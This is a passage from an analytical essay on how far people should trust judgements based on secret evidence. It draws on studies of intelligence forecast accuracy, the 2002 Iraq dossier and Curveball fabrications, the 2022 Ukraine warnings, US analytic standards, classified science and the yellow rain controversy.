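In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011, and found that the analysts tended to be underconfident. This suggests that Heuer's and Ellsberg's worries, which would lead us to expect overconfidence, don't apply to everyone with secret access.

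The forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions of their reports, they attached a probability to each forecast, such as 1 in 10 for the launch of an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that occurred or below 50% to one that did not. Their average squared error was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for giving every event the same probability, equal to how often such events occurred.

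The analysts were also well calibrated. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 1, for example by changing 75% to 90%, would have reduced the gap to about 5 points. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest this was because the analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. Oskamp's judges and the handicappers faced no such pressure.

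The 1,514 forecasts were only some of the unit's predictions. About 16% of its unconditional forecasts had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. Vague forecasts can't be scored as wrong, so excluding them might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. But when Mandel and Barnes treated the forecasts without probabilities as 50% guesses, the average error rose only to 0.097. Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence, among the forecasts they could score in a later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*.

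Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian results would generalise. They pointed out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that the analysts had been right and nearly certain on more than half of them. Forecasters can get excellent scores on easy questions, such as predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes. Experts rated the difficulty of each question after the fact, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. Tetlock and Mellers added that the best teams in the US forecasting tournament, which they had helped to run, achieved similar scores over similar periods.

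The study also had no comparison group without secret access, so it can't show how much the secrets contributed. It does show that people can work with secret material for years without becoming overconfident, at least on short-range questions and under managers who challenge them.

### The claim that volunteers beat cleared analysts by 30%

A more direct test would ask people with and without clearances the same questions. Many people think this test has been run and that volunteers without clearances did about 30% better.

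The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock that won the US government tournament. The project called its most accurate members "superforecasters". Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded in points instead of money.

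The 30% figure first appeared in November 2013, in a Washington Post column by David Ignatius. Ignatius wrote, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. Other papers repeated the figure, including the Washington Times (2014), which reported that the best 1% of the forecasters had been 30% more accurate than people with classified information.

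People usually trace the figure to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, a manager of the government programme, and his colleagues. It covered 139 questions asked between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, and they don't know what Ignatius had seen.

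Goldstein's team found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market, with an average error score of about 0.15 against 0.23. The method was a formula that combined forecasts from both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) compared the project's other ways of combining its volunteers' forecasts and argued that this formula probably accounted for part of the advantage.

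| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Best weighting formula | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because both groups used a prediction market, and there the volunteers roughly tied with the analysts. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done if someone had applied the weighting formula to their forecasts. Leech and Yagudin at first described the formula as a superforecaster method, as some of the project's own publications had, but corrected this after readers objected.

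A tie is still some evidence against secrets giving analysts a large advantage, but the two groups differed in more than their access. The volunteers had joined a forecasting contest, and many had received training. One commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review noted that the analysts could choose their questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. The analysts' access may therefore have helped them, with other disadvantages cancelling out the benefit. The commenter also pointed out that secrecy weakens a classified market by limiting who can trade in it.

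The choice of questions may have helped the volunteers too. The organisers could only ask about events that they could describe without revealing a secret and whose outcomes they could confirm from public information. Intercepted messages might be much more useful for questions that would be hard to include in a public tournament, such as whether a government has a hidden weapons programme.

### Whether reading a secret report helps

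Another study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), collected forecasts from the same people before and after they read restricted material. It used 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports. Five experienced analysts with access to the reports each answered some of the questions. For each question, they gave their own forecast, read the report, estimated the probability it implied, and then updated their own forecast.

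After the analysts read the reports, their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their average squared error fell from 0.194 to 0.150, according to figures in Mandel's *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019). Squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the reports may have prevented some large errors without improving most forecasts. Mandel did not test whether the fall in squared error was larger than chance would produce.

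The details suggest that the reports' reasoning may have been more useful than their conclusions. In 190 cases, an analyst's new forecast moved either towards or away from the probability the analyst thought the report implied.

| How the analyst's forecast moved | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the report's forecast | 72 | 81 |
| Away from the report's forecast | 32 | 5 |

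When analysts moved towards the report's conclusion, they did no better than chance, but when they read its account of the causes and drew the opposite conclusion, they were usually right. One analyst, for example, started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and moved to 25%. There were only 37 such cases, and the five analysts were experienced enough to know when to disagree. Still, someone who heard only the report's conclusion, like the chemist, could not have made these corrections.

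Stastny and Lehner's main finding was that the classified market's forecasts were on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the reports' were. Mandel objected that the forecasts readers inferred from the reports were partly the readers' own opinions, since the two were strongly correlated. He also showed that the five analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's even before they read the reports. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same event will be correlated anyway. By comparing different readers, they estimated that personal opinion explained only about 12% of the variation in what people took the reports to imply. Everyone on both sides of this comparison had a clearance, so it concerns how agencies combine and express judgements, not whether access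 to secret information makes those judgements more accurate.

Much can be lost when analysts put their judgments into words. Analysts' readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. The Canadian unit's carefully calibrated numbers did not reach its readers because the finished reports left them out. People who hold secret information can therefore be well calibrated while outsiders who read the published wording are not.

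The forecasts in this study were also much less well calibrated than the Canadian ones. Events with an apparent probability of 60% to 80% in the reports happened only a third of the time, and the classified market did no better in that range. Stastny and Lehner suspected that their questions were unusually hard. An outsider can't assume that one agency's good record applies to another agency, or even to different questions.

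Outsiders could better judge people who hold secret information if agencies scored the accuracy of those people's predictions. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that US intelligence agencies could do this but don't do it systematically. Scoring the same people on public predictions is a partial substitute. The classified prediction market did score accuracy, but its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts, one of whom estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Of the 25, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% said that people had little interest in numerical probabilities.

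An agency could isolate the value of secret access by randomly giving half of a group of cleared analysts the secret file on each question and the other half only public sources, then combining each half's forecasts by the same method. None of these comparisons used this design.

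## Intelligence analysis: deferring to reports one may not read

Even a government's own specialists may not be allowed to see its secret evidence. In September 2002, some of Britain's few experts on chemical weapons objected to claims about Iraq that the government was about to publish. Officials told them that a report they were not allowed to see answered their doubts, but the man who supplied the report had made it up.

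The official reports of the Butler Review (*Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004) and Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) later reconstructed the case from the secret papers.

### What Brian Jones objected to

The government was preparing a dossier to persuade Parliament and the public that Iraq had to disarm. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of agency heads and senior officials, took responsibility for the dossier's contents, and its chairman, John Scarlett, oversaw the drafting.

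Brian Jones led the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that studied nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He returned from leave six days before the British government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons, and found that his staff thought parts of the draft claimed too much. On 19 September he put their reservations in writing. He wrote that they had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had produced chemical agents since 1998, though they judged that it "probably" had. The next day his chemical weapons expert objected to the Prime Minister's foreword, in which Tony Blair would say he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

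The dispute was therefore about certainty. Jones's director, Paul Roper, asked whether he was saying Iraq had no such weapons. Jones replied that on balance he thought it did have them, but that he was less certain than the draft implied.

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) had issued the hidden report on 11 September. It described new facilities throughout Iraq and staff working seven days a week to speed up production of chemical and biological agents. SIS labelled the source "a new source on trial with direct access". But SIS had never been in contact with this person, and the report did not make clear that the material came through an intermediary. The head of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, hoped for much more from the same source and feared that publicity would lead Saddam Hussein to lock up his weapons scientists. He personally approved a distribution list of twelve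 senior officials.

The published dossier never mentioned the report, and Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that he had forbidden its use and that nothing from it appeared. Scarlett called the report "influential". Both accounts can be true, because a report can make authors more confident without appearing in what they write. The Butler Review concluded that the report had a major effect on how certain the dossier sounded, but readers could not have known where that certainty came from.

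### Who had read the report

Defence Intelligence staff raised their objections at a drafting meeting on 17 September. The SIS representative told them that very sensitive new intelligence supported the wording, and the official running the meeting agreed. Nobody took minutes. According to the evidence they later gave, everyone above Jones then relied on somebody else.

| Person | Had he read it? | What he relied on |
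|---|---|---|
| Brian Jones, branch head | No | Nothing; he recorded his objections |
| Paul Roper, his director | No | A phone call from SIS, and an assurance that French and Cragg had seen the report |
| Tony Cragg, deputy chief of Defence Intelligence | No | His staff's account of the meeting, and the report's good reputation |
| Joe French, chief of Defence Intelligence | Yes, without a briefing | An expectation that his experts had received at least the background |
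| John Scarlett, JIC chairman | Yes | A belief that Defence Intelligence had seen the report and no longer objected |

Nobody with access to the intelligence had the expertise to assess it. Cragg took some comfort from Jones's memo, which he read as confirming that the dossier was "probably right", although Jones's complaint was that the dossier left out the "probably".

The result looked like agreement among several senior people, much as in an information cascade. But the first researchers in a cascade have run a test of their own, whereas no chemical weapons specialist in Defence Intelligence had examined this report.

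Both inquiries called SIS's wish to protect its source understandable. But the Butler Review saw no evidence of an insurmountable obstacle to showing the report to Jones's experts, and French said that specialists regularly got access to restricted material. The experts therefore could not see the report largely because nobody with the authority to share it had decided to.

### Which premises failed

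Jones's superiors acted as if the five premises of the argument for deference were true. At least three of them were not.

The document existed, but when SIS met the Iraqi who had supposedly supplied its information, in June 2003, he denied having provided any of it. Like those who were not allowed to read the document, SIS had relied on an intermediary's word about what someone else knew. An assurance that evidence exists can pass through several honest people without any of them being able to confirm it. The Butler Review thought that long reporting chains like this one helped to explain why so many of Britain's sources on Iraq proved unreliable.

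Nobody suitably qualified had checked the interpretation of the evidence either. SIS's technical staff took the preliminary view that the report should go out, but the few people in British intelligence who could judge every aspect of it worked in Jones's branch, which had not checked it. They might have missed the fabrication, but a second report from the same source suggests that they would have had some clues. That report, which arrived too late to affect the dossier, described Iraqis loading nerve agents into linked hollow glass spheres. One recipient pointed out that these resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*.

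The information passed to Defence Intelligence was incomplete, and the omission would have been easy to avoid. Dearlove said he told the Prime Minister that the source was unproven, but Defence Intelligence heard that SIS "believed it was good intelligence". In the statements that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, neither Cragg nor Roper recalls a warning that the source was on trial. That warning would have helped Jones considerably in judging how far to trust the report, while revealing almost nothing about who the source was.

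The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the JIC's assessments, and SIS seems to have had confidence in its source at the time. One SIS officer later told the Iraq Inquiry that this confidence rested partly on "wishful thinking", and that the service had "marketed" the intelligence before fully validating it.

The remaining premise, independence, was not clearly false, since Jones's branch had not already counted this source under another name. But the report was easy to believe partly because it fitted what almost everyone already thought about Iraq, and it then made them more confident in that view.

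To see how far the assurance should have moved someone in Jones's position, suppose "probably" meant 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Reaching 99% would then take a likelihood ratio of about 42. Even if a report like this was certain to turn up when Iraq was producing chemical agents, it would also have to turn up less than once in 42 times when Iraq was not. So low a rate of false reports is hard to believe, because SIS was under what the same officer called "quite extraordinary pressure" to learn more about Iraq's weapons. The Butler Review examined six main streams of human reporting on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, and after the war three of them were doubtful or discredited. Two of the others had remained credible throughout, and they had described a less worrying situation.

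Jones was also wrong, since Iraq turned out to have no significant stocks of these weapons, but his error was smaller. A forecast of 70% for something false has a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.98 for a forecast of 99%.

### A quiet withdrawal

SIS had doubts about the source by December 2002, and in mid-February 2003 it learned that he had been lying for some time. It did not tell the Prime Minister's office. The invasion of Iraq began in March. On 3 April, SIS reissued the two reports in a combined version to a wider readership, which now included Defence Intelligence. In this version, SIS said that it could not yet verify the details and mentioned the similarity to *The Rock*. SIS did not send it to the senior people who had received the originals.

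SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July 2003. The Iraq Inquiry called the withdrawal "very low key" compared with the way SIS had issued them, and the notice did not go to the Prime Minister's office. Earlier that month an SIS officer had written that the service needed to avoid spreading scepticism about its other reporting on chemical weapons. Blair learned of the withdrawal from the Butler Review, which reported a year later.

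Review by people with security clearance did not correct the problem. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members could see secret papers, reported in September 2003 that it had read the sensitive intelligence and understood why officials had taken the view they did. The committee did not mention that SIS had withdrawn the intelligence, although Dearlove had told it so in July. An outsider who trusted the committee would have become more confident in intelligence that SIS had already withdrawn.

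In January 2004 another inquiry, under Lord Hutton, concluded that senior intelligence officials had considered Jones's concerns and that the JIC had approved the wording. Jones wrote in the New Statesman (2006) that Hutton's report had ignored "a blatant attempt to cover up the truth". The Butler Review found that he had been right to object to the wording.

### Curveball

American intelligence made a similar mistake with a source code-named Curveball, an Iraqi refugee in Germany. He claimed to have worked on lorries that Iraq had fitted out as biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he said, but did not let the Americans interview him. The US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated about a hundred reports from him in 2000 and 2001.

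The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed to examine the failure, reported in March 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator and that the Defense Department's service had not tried to validate his reporting. People who dealt with him had noticed unstable behaviour well before the main US intelligence estimate on Iraq in October 2002. That autumn a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA official that Curveball might be making things up, although CIA leaders later denied receiving the warning. Readers of the estimate did not learn of these doubts, nor did those who heard Secretary of State Colin Powell describe the mobile laboratories to the UN in February 2003.

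According to the commission's report, two CIA analysts lost their posts for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that this contradicts the commission's finding that nobody had politicised the intelligence. The two may be consistent, since managers can punish doubters without any politician asking them to. But the analysts' treatment does suggest that the agreement about Curveball came partly from pressure.

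Britain relied on the same story. The Butler Review describes a refugee, almost certainly Curveball, whose reports on mobile laboratories reached SIS through a foreign intelligence service. When SIS officers questioned him after the war, they found that the reports had left out important details. By his account, the laboratories would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and would have been unsuitable for stockpiling. So even if he had been telling the truth, one direct conversation with him before the war could have removed the JIC's main grounds for thinking that Iraq had fresh stocks of biological agent.

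The corroboration for Curveball was weak too. For two years the JIC noted that nothing else supported his account. In September 2002 a new informant described mobile fermentation units, and the dossier said that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq had mobile facilities. The informant was suspicious of the units but had not connected them with biological weapons. In the United States, one of the other sources was a defector whose information an agency had retracted before the October estimate came out.

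Repetition made the evidence look even stronger. The Silberman-Robb Commission criticised the daily briefings for senior policymakers because their repeated, alarming headlines gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were only a few sources. A president reading them would have counted the same evidence more than once without knowing it.

### Judgements built on earlier judgements

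The US Senate's intelligence committee had published its own findings in July 2004. It blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, and called the result "group think". Analysts, collectors and managers treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions but did not use them.

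The committee also described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward. Suppose one analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has restarted a programme. A second is 80% sure that, if the programme has restarted, it has produced an agent. A third is 80% sure that, if it has produced an agent, the agent has been loaded into weapons. The chance that all three things have happened is 51%, but someone who reads only the last assessment will probably take away 80%.

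The Butler Review describes a 1990 JIC report that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon. The report relied on a single informant, whom the agencies described as a new source of unestablished reliability. Little new intelligence on plague arrived over the next twelve years, and most of it was historical or unconvincing. British assessments nevertheless kept listing plague among the agents that Iraq "possibly" or "probably" had, until March 2003. Iraq's denials did not change these assessments, because analysts expected Iraq to lie. In 1996 the JIC wrote that Iraq had "not yet admitted" to work on plague.

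The evidence for "dusty mustard", a powdered form of mustard agent, was firmer, because British experts had examined a munition filled with it. Yet JIC assessments did not mention it after February 1993. How long a claim stayed in the assessments seems to have depended little on how strong the evidence for it was.

The Butler Review also looked for groupthink in the JIC's work, and attributed much of the trouble to overcorrection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had suspected. Such underestimates affected later assessments more than past overestimates did. Worst-case estimates, which made sense for planning a battle, then risked losing their caveats and becoming the "prevailing wisdom".

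### Was the belief reasonable?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and a later book that the official inquiries had wrongly assumed that a bad result must come from bad reasoning. He thought the available evidence made it more plausible that Iraq had active weapons programmes than that it did not. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden its programmes from inspectors and was enduring sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating. Better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

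Jervis also doubted that "groupthink" was the right word. Janis had described close-knit groups, but the belief that Iraq still had banned weapons extended across large agencies and many countries, including some that opposed the war. The Butler Review notes that even Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, had a gut feeling that Iraq still had them.

Jones's branch is a useful test of this argument because its members reached their view without the false report and still thought Iraq was probably producing chemical agents. The report's main effect was to turn "probably" into near certainty, as Jervis's account would predict.

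His defence is weaker for the months that followed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and did not find the weapons. Someone who had been 70% sure in September should have become less sure with each well-chosen site that turned out to be empty. The Iraq Inquiry found that the dossier's judgements instead went unchallenged until the invasion, and that officials did not take Iraq's denials seriously.

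The difference between "probably" and "beyond doubt" also mattered more here than in most research. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a country possesses banned weapons has a strong reason to let inspectors continue, while someone who has no doubt will see little point in waiting.

### The warnings about Ukraine

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the dossier had damaged trust in government statements, especially those based on intelligence that outsiders could not verify. It thought governments might find it harder to win support for military action on such evidence. Six years later, many people did not believe a warning from the United States and Britain that turned out to be true.

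American officials began telling allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was planning a large-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then made an unusual amount of their intelligence public. In early December the Washington Post described an unclassified intelligence document that included satellite photographs and warned of an offensive involving up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 the White House accused Russia of preparing a staged attack as a pretext for invasion, and the British government named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as a future leader. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces crossed the border six days later.

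The two governments released mostly conclusions. On 3 February the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked to see the declassified information behind this. Price replied that he had just delivered it, meaning the announcement itself.

Commercial satellites had photographed the troops, so anyone could check that part of the warning. The evidence about what Putin meant to do with the troops was secret, and allied services disagreed about his intentions. In March 2022 the head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion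 began and had to leave by road. Britain and the Baltic states were much more willing to believe the warning.

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy project, which regularly polls scholars of international relations, asked them that winter whether Russia would use further military force against Ukraine within a year. Only a slim majority said yes.

Memories of Iraq explain part of the doubt. François Heisbourg, a French security expert, told the Washington Post that American intelligence had a reputation for being open to political manipulation. But Burkhard's explanation did not mention Iraq. The French had seen the same troops and reasoned that an invasion would be a terrible mistake for Russia, which was a fair assessment of the consequences. Analysts of Iraq had similarly assumed that Saddam Hussein would not endure sanctions to protect weapons he did not have. In both cases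 people without good evidence of a leader's plans relied on what a sensible leader would do. The hidden report in 2002 reinforced the analysts' mistake, whereas the hidden evidence in 2022 would have corrected the French.

There were also reasons to give the warnings more weight than the Iraq dossier. They were specific, and events would confirm or refute them within weeks, so an administration that was bluffing would soon have been embarrassed. The speakers also had different aims. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, acknowledged the comparison with Iraq at the UN on 17 February and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one".

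A sceptic could fairly answer that this made the warnings hard to refute, because if Russia had not invaded, Washington could have said that the publicity had stopped it. The fake video never appeared in the form Price had described, and outsiders cannot tell whether exposure prevented it or the intelligence was wrong.

Disbelief also did harm. President Zelensky complained in late January that the warnings were spreading panic, and Ukraine ordered a general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. He later said that raising the alarm months earlier would have severely damaged the economy, so the delay was partly a choice. Still, a government that gave the warning its proper weight could have taken some cheap precautions sooner. It is harder to tell how many people the releases persuaded. Western governments agreed on sanctions quickly, and many observers give the warnings some of the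 credit, but by then the invasion had shown that the warnings were right.

### Describing a source without identifying it

After Iraq, both countries tried to give readers more of the information Jones had lacked. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that, since the Butler Review, the front page of every JIC assessment had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. The review also recommended a confidential outlet for dissenting staff in Defence Intelligence and called for challenge to become a routine part of assessment.

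The US reforms are more detailed. Intelligence Community Directive 206, from 2007, requires analysts to cite the reports they use and describe what bears on the sources' credibility. The description can leave out the source's name and still cover how the source got the information, how old it is, whether the source has a motive to mislead and whether anyone has validated the source. Jones could have used such a description of the British report of 11 September 2002 without seeing the report itself. An honest one might have read: "untested source, reached through an intermediary, whom we have not been able to question".

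A companion directive, number 203, instructs analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to explain the basis for their confidence. Since 2015 it has also assigned ranges of probability to words that express likelihood.

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
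| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must keep this probability separate from their confidence in the evidence, so that readers can tell a well-supported judgment that an event is likely from a guess based on thin evidence. Jones's "probably" would have fallen in the "likely" band, and no band includes "beyond doubt".

There is little direct evidence that these standards have made intelligence more accurate, because nobody has published a comparison of forecasts made before and after the standards took effect. Researchers have tested parts of the system, with mixed results.

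Readers do not always absorb a table like this one. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, found that people interpreted the words more in line with their official meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words in the text than when they had to consult a separate table. The reports that Stastny and Lehner studied were written after the first version of the standards, but experienced analysts still often interpreted the same report very differently.

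The bands also lose information. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that rounding forecasts from the US government tournament to the seven categories made them less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. A shift from 57% to 78% could matter a great deal to a decision, but both probabilities would be reported as "likely".

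Supervisors need to know whether analysts are following the standards, which is also difficult to judge. Marcoci and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, asked people to grade reports against the criteria in Directive 203. Individual graders were too inconsistent to rely on, but the average of several graders' scores was much more reliable.

The reliability of a source's description also depends on how well the source was checked. Two witnesses told the Butler Review that SIS had weakened its checks in the 1990s, when it moved the officers who assessed the quality of reports into the teams that produced them. Those officers, who were increasingly junior, then answered to team leaders who needed results. Dearlove replied that SIS had since introduced a much tougher process for evaluating sources, but accepted that it had not been fully applied in one case. SIS had described the source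 in that case as having "direct access", which would have misled a reader who trusted the label.

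## Classified science: how errors are found when critics lack access

British officials kept Brian Jones from reading one report, but in classified science, governments keep most researchers from reading the work of whole fields. Either people with clearances find the mistakes in that work, or outsiders have to find them from the little they can see.

### How large the secret literature is

Using three comparisons, Galison estimated in 2004 that the classified world was "on the order of five to ten times larger" than the open literature that reaches libraries.

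| What Galison compared | Secret | Open | Secret divided by open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in a year | 250–330 million | 60 million (Harvard's libraries) | 4 to 5.5 |
| Pages held | 4–8 billion | 7.5 billion (Library of Congress) | 0.5 to 1 |
| People | 4 million with clearances | 500,000 college professors | 8 |

Galison based the yearly figure on the 33 million classification decisions that US officials made in 2001, at about ten pages each. He subtracted the pages they declassified to get the lower number. To estimate the total held, he multiplied the yearly figure by 25, then halved the result in case the rate had grown steadily from zero.

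The comparison of pages held doesn't support a figure of five to ten, and the other two comparisons have problems. The government had earlier estimated that a typical secret document had only three pages, which would cut the yearly total to about 100 million pages, less than twice what Harvard added. More than 99% of the classification decisions in 2001 only marked documents that drew on something already secret. Libraries don't collect the memos and drafts of open research, so Galison was comparing secret paperwork with open books. Many of the four million people with clearances must have been soldiers, guards and clerks who did no research.

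Galison also estimated the number of classified pages from the $5.5 billion a year that the government spent on protecting secrets. The Department of Energy spent about 30 cents per document, from which he derived 7.5 billion pages. But $5.5 billion divided by 30 cents gives about 18 billion documents, and much of the money pays for things like guards and background checks. He warned that nobody has a good idea of the total. His figures show that the government keeps an enormous amount of secret paper, but they don't show that there is more secret science than open science.

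Galison also argued that secrecy protects bad projects. Billions of dollars went into work that he thinks open review would have stopped, such as a nuclear-powered aircraft. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft cost $2.7 billion and a secret missile cost $3.9 billion, and both failed. But open projects can be expensive failures too, and Galison doesn't compare the failure rates of secret and open projects.

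Sometimes people use secrecy to leave a rival's mistake uncorrected. Nuclear scientists in the United States stopped publishing on fission before the country entered the Second World War. German physicists did not learn how well pure graphite slows neutrons, and spent the war trying to build a reactor with heavy water instead. Galison attributes this to the publication ban. Some historians think the Germans suspected that impurities had spoiled their graphite test and rejected pure graphite mainly because of its cost, in which case the ban mattered less.

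### Review by people with clearances

Secret science has its own versions of open criticism. American defence scientists have published in classified journals, and bomb designers present their results to one another at classified conferences. Agencies that make and break codes have similar arrangements. In 1952 the government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Since 1960 a group of mostly academic scientists called JASON has spent its summers studying problems for the Pentagon and other agencies, with access to secret material.

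There are good reasons to think these arrangements are enough. Most people who understand nuclear weapons design already have clearances, so opening the files would add few competent critics. Rival laboratories can win money and prestige by finding each other's mistakes, and advisers with university posts can risk annoying the agencies that consult them.

Experiments also expose errors, even when outsiders aren't allowed to observe. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The test made the mistake obvious to everyone at Los Alamos, but too late to prevent fallout from reaching inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

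Internal review caught a major error in measurements of the X-ray laser, another of Galison's examples. Livermore was developing the laser in the 1980s to destroy Soviet missiles with beams powered by a nuclear explosion. Early underground tests seemed to show very bright beams. Weapons physicists then realised that reflectors in the measuring instruments had been glowing too, which made the laser look brighter than it was.

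By then Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore, had sent enthusiastic letters about the laser to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, drafted a letter correcting one of them, but the director would not let him send it. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985, and the public learned of the dispute mainly from reporters. The physicists had found the error without outside help, but they couldn't make sure that the people relying on the result heard about it.

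Secrecy also weakens internal review. Galison notes that the "need to know" rule, which limits people to the secrets their own work requires, stops classifiers in different fields from exchanging information. Competition between laboratories has limits too, because although Los Alamos could gain by faulting a Livermore design, neither laboratory had much to gain by showing that a whole class of weapon was unnecessary.

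### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mould toxins called trichothecenes. Refugees from Laos's Hmong minority had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. They handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in some samples, and in the blood and urine of people who said they had been attacked. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts that officials also said they had "compelling" secret evidence, which they refused to release.

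In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 yellow samples, and that all of them were mostly pollen. US officials announced the pollen finding in November 1982 and suggested that the pollen helped to keep the toxin in victims' lungs. One official called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

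Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, doubted this explanation. He could investigate it because the yellow spots were not secret. Australian and Canadian government scientists gave him samples, and he took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution. She found that the spots contained pollen from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots, even on the same leaf, had the same mixture, which would be strange for a weapon made in the Soviet Union.

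Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee droppings. He and Meselson went to Thailand in March 1984 with a Thai bee expert. There they saw bees, flying too high to be easily visible, cover an acre or more with identical-looking yellow spots within a few minutes.

Other laboratories could not confirm the toxin results. The US Army tested 251 samples from the alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported the highest level tested negative at both the British and the US Army laboratories.

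Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before these tests, and Tucker cites a US Navy study in which the toxins disappeared from leaves within a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that nobody has shown such decay under the laboratories' storage conditions. They add that decay inside the body makes the positive blood tests harder to believe. An Army study of monkeys found that a blood test could usefully detect the poisoning only within about six hours, whereas most refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took their blood.

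Blood tests support the charge only if people who were attacked test positive more often than people who weren't. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that all the control samples were negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by a military intelligence analyst that lists 24 positives among 146 controls. A positive test is strong evidence if no controls tested positive, but if 24 did, its likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and it is almost worthless as evidence. Somebody may have confused the two groups, since both totals are 146.

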